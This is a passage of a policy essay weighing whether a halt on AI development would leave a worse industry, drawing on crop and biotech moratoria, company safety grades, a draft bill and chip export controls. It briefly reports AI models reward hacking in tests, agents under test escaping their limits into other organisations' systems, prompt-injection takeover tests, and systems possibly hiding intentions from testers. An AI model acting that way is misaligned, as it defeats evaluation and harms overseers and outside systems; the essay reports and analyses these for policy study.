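The law divides the plants into two categories. NGT-1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, the law treats them like ordinary plants. NGT-2 covers plants with more complex changes, which remain subject to the GM rules, including risk assessment, labelling and each country's right to forbid cultivation. The law will apply two years after it enters into force (The Brussels Times, *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*), so not before the summer of 2028.

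The restart will come about thirty years after the moratorium began, and it will be only partial. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide can't qualify as NGT-1, though these two traits made the first GM crops successful elsewhere.

The argument over the law has moved from safety towards ownership. Parliament rejected amendments that would have restricted patents on gene-edited plants. Instead, developers applying for NGT-1 status must disclose the relevant patents they know of, according to Shaw (2026), in *European Parliament Approves NGT Regulation*. Organic farming groups warn that a few companies could gain control of Europe's seeds, and the Commission has promised to study the effects of patents within a year of the law entering into force. If the critics are right, Europe will have waited decades and then restarted with a more concentrated industry than it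 had in 1998. But most of the mergers during that wait would probably have happened anyway.

### Do halts become permanent?

If a halt never ended, there would be no later AI industry that could be worse than today's. The objection that a halt might become permanent is therefore separate from the path-dependence argument, and the same halt can't lead to both outcomes. Many people who oppose a halt hold both views, and Bostrom's worries include a permanent ban.

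Barnett divided past moratoria into two groups:

| Soon lifted | Became indefinite bans |
|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 |
| Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Human cloning |
| Some genetic screening in the United States, 2013 | Editing human genes that children would inherit |

He put the chance of a long AI halt at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined a long halt as legal restrictions with no fixed end that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban it openly, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a temporary pause. He cited Germany as an example of the last, because it suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months in 2011 and later closed them all.

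He expected a halt on AI to be extended by default. Nobody can prove that a new system is safe, and a system might hide its intentions from the people testing it. The overhang would also grow during the halt, so ending it would look more dangerous each year. People who opposed AI for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, could join the campaign to keep the halt.

His two groups are less distinct than they look. The nuclear powers' 1958 testing moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and soon set off the largest bomb in history. The 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, but hundreds more followed underground. The American government lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function research in 2017, and President Trump ordered a new one in 2025. Genetically modified crops in Europe don't fit either group well, because the formal halt ended after about five years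 but cultivation never recovered.

Grace (2026), by contrast, thinks there is little risk of not restarting AI for an extremely long time. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, a list of quickly written opinions from November, she compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let others put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also finds it odd to assume that people today are so much more capable of acting than people in the future. She admits that she may be missing something.

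*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that Grace guessed were valuable and that people had restrained for reasons of safety or ethics, including GM foods, nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. The list shows, as she intended, that restraint is common and that economic pressure doesn't always win. But it also gives her opponents some help, because several of the restraints lasted for decades. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, even though the infection killed about 500,000 people a year and people still knew how useful a vaccine would be.

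Part of the disagreement is about how long counts as long. Barnett's threshold is ten years, while Grace is thinking of something closer to forever. Suppose that half of all AI halts lasted more than ten years, and that the chance of a restart stayed the same every year. The share still in force after $t$ years would be

$$2^{-t/10}$$

Only about one in a thousand would last a century, so Barnett and Grace could both be right. But halts may become harder to end as they age, because officials build careers on enforcing them and the people who wanted to restart find other work. If the share still in force were instead

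$$\frac{10}{10+t}$$

half would still last more than ten years, but one in eleven would last a century. The dispute therefore turns on whether old halts are harder to end than new ones. Europe's experience with crops suggests that they can be, though the law of 2026 shows that even an old one can loosen.

A pause could also become permanent if investors withdrew. The blog post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably mean an AI winter, because investment depends on momentum. Once that momentum was gone, only the steady improvement of computer chips would drive progress. wolajacy sees this as a reason to think superintelligence might never arrive.

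The mechanism supports a long delay better than it supports "never". Barnett noted that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If investment fell permanently by 90 per cent, the remaining money would buy as much computing as before in about seven to ten years, provided chips kept improving at that rate without the AI industry's money.

Barnett's own argument also gives reason to doubt that a halt would be permanent. Because training keeps getting cheaper, he thought governments could sustain a halt for more than a few decades only with something like a global police state. He presented this as a drawback of trying, but it is equally a reason to expect most attempts to fail, and a halt that fails after twenty years could lead to a worse industry.

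### Why one halt ended sooner

| | Recombinant DNA | European crops |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the halt | The scientists doing the work | Governments, on companies |
| What stopped | A few types of experiment | All new approvals |
| Planned way out | A meeting early the next year | New laws, with no date |
| Who could delay a restart | Mainly the NIH | A handful of governments |
| Who stood to gain from a restart | The scientists who had stopped | Mainly farmers and seed companies |

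The biologists of 1974 were unusually well placed to pause their research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases of self-restraint somewhat similar to AI. Such efforts were more likely when the field was small, the risk was obvious, respected scientists supported them, and governments seemed ready to step in. Biology in 1974 met all of these conditions, but AI in 2026 is not a small field.

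The biologists were probably able to restart mainly because the people who had called the halt wanted to get back to work. They also studied the danger through experiments under strict containment, and the results justified looser rules. European regulators collected plenty of evidence about GM crops too, but many opponents objected to industrial farming or corporate control of seeds, and no safety test could answer those objections. An AI halt would attract both opponents worried about safety and opponents with objections that safety tests couldn't answer.

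A fixed end date does not guarantee that a moratorium will end on schedule. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops in 2005, and their parliament has extended it repeatedly. Peru adopted a ten-year moratorium in 2011 and later extended it to 2035.

AI has far more direct users than GM seeds had, and their demand supports Grace's view that people would want to restart. But users may push less for a restart if they can keep using existing models during the halt. Similarly, European livestock farmers could buy imported GM feed, so they had little reason to fight for the right to grow GM crops.

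## Today's frontier companies: is the present landscape a favourable one?

The historical cases show what can happen to an industry when work stops, but not whether today's AI industry is worth protecting from a halt. The path-dependence argument assumes that the present landscape is better than the likely alternatives and would last if left alone. The available evidence suggests that the leading companies take more precautions than those just behind them, but there is much less reason to expect this to continue.

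### Founders who feared AI

People who warned about AI helped found Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the three companies with the best safety grades in 2026. Shane Legg started DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and a year later he called AI his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

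Much of this happened by chance. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first big investor, through a conference on the future of AI. Facebook tried to buy DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Musk backed OpenAI partly because he had fallen out with Larry Page, one of Google's founders, over whether AI was dangerous.

In 2010 hardly anyone in computing took the dangers of AI seriously, but by 2026 heads of government were discussing them. People who founded AI companies after a halt would be much more likely to have heard the warnings, whether or not they acted on them, so a new industry's concern for safety would depend less on the kind of chance meetings that may have shaped today's leaders. The current founders' fears also added competitors. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders were unhappy with OpenAI, so each group started another company racing to build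 the technology that worried them.

### Policies, boards and employees

All three companies publish safety policies that set out precautions for dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that these policies sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

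OpenAI's ownership structure had a serious test in November 2023, when its non-profit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't keep him out when employees and investors both opposed it. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. A non-profit foundation still appoints those directors.

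Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it set up a trust whose members own no shares in the company and can elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. However, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Google DeepMind has less protection than either. It is part of Alphabet, and in 2021 Google ended talks about giving it more independence.

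Outsiders also see some of the work. Anthropic already has evaluators working inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). OpenAI got the best grade for risk assessment in the institute's index, partly because it involves a range of external testers.

Employees are another check. In July 2026 people working at AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and Amodei gave his September essay nearly the same title. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) counts employees' warnings among the events that had changed the politics of AI regulation by October. Managers don't have to act on a letter, but these employees have power because they are hard to replace. In 2023 OpenAI's employees used that power to bring back a chief executive the board had removed.

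### What the safety grades measure

The institute's index, published in July 2026, is the broadest comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Seven researchers and governance experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert graded every area against a fixed standard and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

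| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded | F |

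The three leaders average 2.32 points and the other six average 0.75. If a halt put three of these nine companies in the lead at random, the new leaders would average 1.27 points, and the typical grade at the front would fall from a C+ to a D. This is the best numerical support for the claim that a halt would put less careful companies in the lead.

The leaders' advantage is smaller in existential safety, the area that matters most to people who fear a catastrophe. It covers companies' plans for keeping control of systems at least as capable as people, and no company scored above a D+. (The institute's summary gives the highest grade as a C-, but its table shows nothing that high.) The experts called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". If they are right, a halt might replace companies that have poor plans with companies that have none, which would be a loss but perhaps not a large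 one.

The grades also depend partly on openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, so a company that publishes little loses marks even if its private practices are good. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach. The institute organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so its experts may be harsher than others, but harshness towards every company wouldn't explain why some rank above others.

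eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. The AI safety company Gray Swan measures behaviour more directly. Its tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes, covers 17 tests of models working as agents, meaning that they carry out tasks on their own. One test measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task:

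- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, the lowest rate.
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent.
- xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. The results for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI fit the institute's ranking, but Google's do not. Google's larger models did best on a different test, which measured how often an attacker's hidden instructions could take over a model. So safety can vary a good deal between one company's products, and it would be a mistake to treat the three leaders as equally careful.

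### Broken promises and escaped agents

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included a promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed this promise. Under the new version, it would hold back only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This reasoning closely resembles the path-dependence argument. But if Bostrom is right that any lead is only a few months, a promise that depends on a significant lead may never apply. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

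Once Anthropic removed the promise, outsiders could no longer hold the company to a rule it had set in advance. Anthropic could still choose to pause, and it delayed a training run nine months later.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had escaped their intended limits and entered other organisations' real computer systems. The two companies had the highest safety grades, but the experts had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the disclosures. The incidents show that good policies and well-staffed safety teams did not keep test systems contained. They are weaker evidence about how the leaders compare with other companies, because a company that tests or publishes less would have fewer incidents to report.

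Theft of models could also end the present arrangement, even without a halt. The RAND Corporation rates how well a company protects its models' parameters on a five-level scale. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level three, which may not stop skilled hackers working for a government, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Anthropic admitted in August that its security was insufficient against such attackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. A state that copied the best models would gain much of the leaders' technical advantage without gaining their safety staff.

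### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept regular reviews by outside evaluators. The dispute over the draft was mostly about how the government could stop a dangerous model.

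Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the conditions under which the government could suspend a model. The government would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

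Hashim objected that developers could choose and pay their evaluators, who would need no licence and might compete to offer the least demanding review. The draft would require the judge to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but it did not mention the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also override some state laws and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was more afraid of a government using rules against Anthropic than of one unable to enforce rules against everyone.

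That fear had some basis. The Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was "pretty reasonable" and offered more than other leading developers had, although it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives that July. He pointed out that someone serious about safety might still want to limit emergency powers that a president could abuse.

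David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, criticised the draft from the other side, complaining that it would cover too much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups (*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики*, 2026). Two days after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state law and to reconsider the risk thresholds and the rules for evaluators. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, in a statement that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces with critical replies. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress to let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum.

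This episode counts against the idea that a safety-minded company will reliably use its influence to strengthen regulation. It also shows that public criticism could make such a company change its position within days, whereas a rival with no reputation for safety would have had less to lose. But others in the industry may not follow Anthropic's lead. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the response to Amodei's proposals outside the company as chilly.

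### Competition and the stock market

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock, a record sum according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares rose from $83 to $97.17 on the first day, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed that June.

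Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and not to bend to "either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic's spending commitments will make that promise expensive to keep. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports about $895 billion in commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. The total is about eleven times Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of October, which was $81 billion. The company can meet these commitments only by growing, and it grows by selling better models.

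Anthropic's listing raised enough money to pay the first year's bills, which makes a short pause easier to afford. It also requires the company to publish its accounts and risks, so outsiders can see how large its commitments are. Public benefit status gives directors a legal reason to put safety above profit in a particular case, but only shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the public purpose. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of the shares and Google about 13 per cent, and both compete with Anthropic.

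Companies also face pressure from governments and courts. Moran (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such a lawsuit could make companies more cautious, while investors and competitors push them the other way.

The grades don't suggest that companies are becoming more cautious. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, only Meta improved and four got worse, including OpenAI. This is at best a weak sign of a trend, because half a year is a short period and the experts may have changed how they weighed the evidence.

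How much the decline matters depends on when decisive AI systems arrive. Suppose there is a chance $d$ each year that today's careful companies lose either their lead or their caution. The chance that they still have both after $t$ years is

$$(1-d)^t$$

If $d$ is 15 per cent, the chance is 72 per cent after two years but only 20 per cent after ten. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2028 therefore has more reason to value the present landscape than someone who expects it in 2036. Many opponents of a halt think superintelligence is far off, so they should give little weight to the good qualities of today's companies.

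### Four possible replacements

The table compares today's three leaders with four possible replacements. The last column gives the basis for each judgement.

| Who leads | Safety practices | What outsiders can see | Who could restrain it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's three leaders | Grades of C to C+ | Policies, test results, some inside access | Governments, staff, customers, owners | Evidence |
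| A state or military project | Unknown; probably strong on secrecy | Very little | The government that runs it | Mostly guesswork |
| Chinese open-weight developers | Grades of F to D- | The models themselves, few policies | Chinese officials before release, nobody afterwards | Evidence for today's companies |
| Meta or xAI | D+ and F | Safety frameworks, with gaps | Much the same groups as today | Evidence for today's companies |
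| Many small firms | Unknown; would vary widely | Would vary widely | Regulators, if they could keep track | Guesswork |

Nobody has graded a state or military frontier AI project, so comparing one with today's companies relies on history. In July 1945, about 70 scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, signed a petition asking President Truman to limit the bomb's use. The army classified the petition, and it probably never reached him. By contrast, company employees were able to publish their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

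A state project might do better in other ways. To protect their models from foreign hackers, companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks and restrict what employees can see. Military organisations do both routinely. A single national project would also end the race between companies in the same country, though it might speed up the race between countries.

The present industry isn't fully separate from the military either. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed bans on military uses of their models. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and clashed with the Pentagon over military use. A private company could at least refuse, even if it lost a customer. The US government can also already slow releases without running its own AI project. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that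 OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request.

The institute found no published safety framework at three Chinese open-weight developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and attributed their grades largely to Chinese regulation. Z.ai was the most open of the three and had some means of responding to incidents, while Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. On present evidence, these companies do worse than the leaders, and nobody can withdraw their models once the weights are released.

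It is less certain that Chinese developers would take the lead if American companies stopped. They keep up partly through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, that distillation explains about half of why Chinese models are so close behind. Ball's employer benefits from that claim, and he offered no calculation. But if he is even roughly right, an American halt would leave Chinese developers without better models to copy, and they would slow down too. They could still overtake American companies eventually, particularly during a long halt.

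Alexander originally feared large technology firms with weaker safety staff, and his example was Facebook, now Meta. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ after it published a fuller safety framework, though the institute criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. xAI became less careful, and the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. These two companies show that a firm trying to catch up with the leaders can become either more or less careful.

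Today's frontier companies might also survive a halt as part of a larger firm. If Amazon or Microsoft bought one that ran out of money during a halt, it would probably get the safety team and its methods too. Google has kept DeepMind's safety researchers for more than a decade, although it did not give the company the independence its founders wanted. A new owner might be less patient than Google after years without revenue from new models.

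If a halt made computing cheap, dozens of small companies might start building advanced AI. Mistral, the smallest developer in the index by most measures, came last, but one company can't represent all small firms. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is also small and says its only goal is to build a safe system.

The framework behind Anthropic's draft bill would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Many small firms could therefore reach dangerous capabilities without being covered, unless lawmakers lowered the thresholds as computing got cheaper. But no single company would have as much power as today's leaders. People who fear accidents would probably dislike this outcome more than people who fear that one company will dominate.

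The grades describe Meta and the Chinese companies as they are now, under today's rules and some way behind the leaders. A company that took the lead after a halt would get more attention from governments, might hire people from the former leaders, and could face new laws. So even the better-supported comparisons require a guess about how the replacements would change.

### Do safety-minded staff help?

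The value of having today's companies in the lead depends heavily on the people who work there because they worry about AI. Defenders of these companies argue that if such people refused to join, the companies would still exist, but a smaller share of the staff would care about the danger. Fewer safety researchers would have access to the newest models, and fewer respected experts could warn politicians from direct experience. An employee who worries about safety may also be the one who notices a problem and insists on delaying a release.

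Critics reply that talented people speed up a company's work whatever their reasons for joining. They also make the company look responsible, which helps it recruit, raise money and win over regulators. Salaries, shares and daily contact with enthusiastic colleagues may change what the employees believe. In October 2026 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. His advice appeared in Transformer, which also published Hashim's article.

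The history of ChatGPT supports both sides. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. They hoped it would help keep advanced AI under human control, but OpenAI later used it to turn a raw language model into a product that millions of people wanted. Amodei had helped lead the work on that model's predecessor, GPT-3. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

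Safety-minded staff probably sped up the field, and one company's restraint did little to slow it. Nobody can say whether the world is safer as a result, because that would require comparing today's industry with one that never had such staff. It may be more useful to distinguish between jobs, since someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour adds less to the race than someone who makes training more efficient, even if both have the same worries.

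A halt that scattered these employees would do little harm if critics are right that they mostly speed up AI development, but if their defenders are right, it matters a lot whether they would come back.

### Would they return after a halt?

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, which then broke up the safety team they had led. Leike joined Anthropic within the month, and Sutskever soon started his own company. Both stayed in AI after losing confidence in their employer, but they had other AI companies to go to, which would not be true during a general halt.

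Safety researchers might find it easier than other staff to keep working in their field. Universities, non-profits and government institutes could employ them to study existing models, and a government worried enough to halt AI would have reason to pay for this. Engineers who specialise in training larger models would have to find other software jobs. But when the halt ended, people who had supported it might refuse to help restart development, while those who had always wanted to go faster would apply immediately.

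Suppose that 20 per cent of a company's staff are safety-minded. If half of them return after a halt, along with 80 per cent of their colleagues, their share of the staff falls to about 14 per cent. If the rates are reversed, it rises to about 29 per cent. There is no good evidence about which is closer to the truth. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research all had laboratories to go back to seven months later, so their case is a poor guide to whether people would return after ten years of doing something else.

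Some people who want a halt would rather the old teams did not return together. They argue that a company waiting to restart has investors, contracts and habits that favour a quick restart, so its researchers are badly placed to judge whether restarting is safe. They think the researchers should spend the halt at organisations that gain nothing from ending it. This would preserve their knowledge while breaking up the companies that opponents of a halt want to protect.

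## The chip supply chain: does public leverage weaken during a halt?

A government that wants AI developers to change course has to be able to find and stop them. In late 2026 it still can, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips that only a few companies know how to make. According to the leverage version of the path-dependence argument, a halt would waste this advantage, because methods would keep improving and developers would need far fewer chips when work resumed. But better methods weaken public leverage with or without a halt, so the argument works only if a halt makes that leverage weaken faster.

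### From lithography machines to data centres

Making a chip starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the commercial machines that use it. Most later stages are nearly as concentrated, although market share figures are rough because estimates differ in what they include.

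| Stage | Main companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | All |
| Fast memory that sits beside the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC | Usually put at about 90% |
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | Well over half; less if the count includes chips Google and Amazon design for themselves |
| Large data centres | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and a few others | Most of the world's AI computing power |

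In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) describes how governments could use this concentration to restrain AI. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. (Matthew Barnett, who wrote about indefinite pauses, is a different person.) Under his plan, governments would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Rival states would inspect each other's sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the START nuclear treaties. People could keep using existing models.

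These controls have to be in place before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run the finished model. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model is gone.

### What export controls have done

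The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which provides some evidence of what control over chips can achieve. In December 2025, President Trump relaxed the rules to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful but older chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that controlled sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

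Beijing then limited imports to protect its domestic chipmakers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. In November Nvidia stopped shipping them. It could afford to lose those sales, because its licensed sales to China had been $2.4 billion in the previous quarter and it forecast total revenue of $130 billion for the next, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

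Chinese companies had also been renting computing power abroad. Under US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States need a licence to supply Chinese clients with large amounts of it. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate that overseas data centres provide roughly 30 per cent of Chinese firms' AI computing. The effects appeared almost at once:

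- Tencent said that a future version of its Hunyuan model might take longer to develop.
- Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres.
- Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The controls have not fully worked, however. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

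Every new restriction also gives China more reason to build its own supply chain. Huawei's Ascend chips are usable, though they still lag behind Nvidia's, and Chinese manufacturers have to use older lithography machines because ASML cannot sell them its best ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. New chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, as Peter Barnett points out, but a halt could last that long too. If the United States halted alone and kept its export controls, China would have the motive and the time to escape them. A halt that included China would depend much less on those controls, because each government could police its own companies and inspect the other's.

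### How better methods reduce the need for chips

Regulators often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that EU law sets its main threshold at $10^{25}$ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, set one at $10^{26}$.

Suppose that a model trained with $10^{26}$ operations today is at the edge of what governments consider safe. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years the same capability takes only

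$$\frac{10^{26}}{g^t}$$

operations. An earlier study of language models put $g$ at about three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about six. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated how much capability extra computing buys, and they attributed the remaining progress to better methods. The three families gave very different answers, so their full range runs from one (no improvement at all) to 50.

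The table shows the effect of different rates, assuming a 100-day training run on chips that each perform $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. Such a run takes about 29,000 chips today.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed after five years | Years until eight chips are enough |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5-fold | $1.3\times10^{25}$ | 3,800 | 20 |
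| Threefold | $4\times10^{23}$ | 120 | 7.5 |
| Sixfold | $1.3\times10^{22}$ | 4 | 4.6 |

Inspectors can find a building with 29,000 chips, but a single server holds eight, and companies and universities own a great many such servers. Chips are also getting cheaper. If the computing that a dollar buys grew 1.3-fold a year on top of the threefold yearly improvement, a $100 million training run would cost about $110,000 after five years.

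Governments could respond by lowering the threshold every year, but they would then have to watch many more people and deal with distributed training, in which developers split one run across many small sites. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled developer might evade both. He thinks control through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model.

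All of this also happens if development continues. Today's capabilities become cheap just as quickly, and the leading companies build more dangerous ones on top of them. The calculation would count against a halt only if methods improved at least as fast during it.

### Would methods keep improving?

Researchers find better methods by running experiments, some of which need a lot of computing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where past gains came from by removing improvements from a small language model and measuring how much more computing it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten, whereas an earlier estimate had put the gains from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

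Two changes that matter more in larger models could explain much of the gap. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues found it about eight times as efficient as the older design in small tests, and they extrapolate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of large models in 2017. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that limits on computing, including legal ones, "may substantially slow" progress in methods. Their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way.

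Peter Barnett had reached almost the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he listed 36 innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that even the strictest chip controls would not stop language models from improving, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a model that came close to the frontier on restricted hardware.

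Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation. He left out failed attempts and most of the later tests that showed the ideas still worked in large models. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, so a limit that would have allowed half of the past innovations might allow far fewer future ones.

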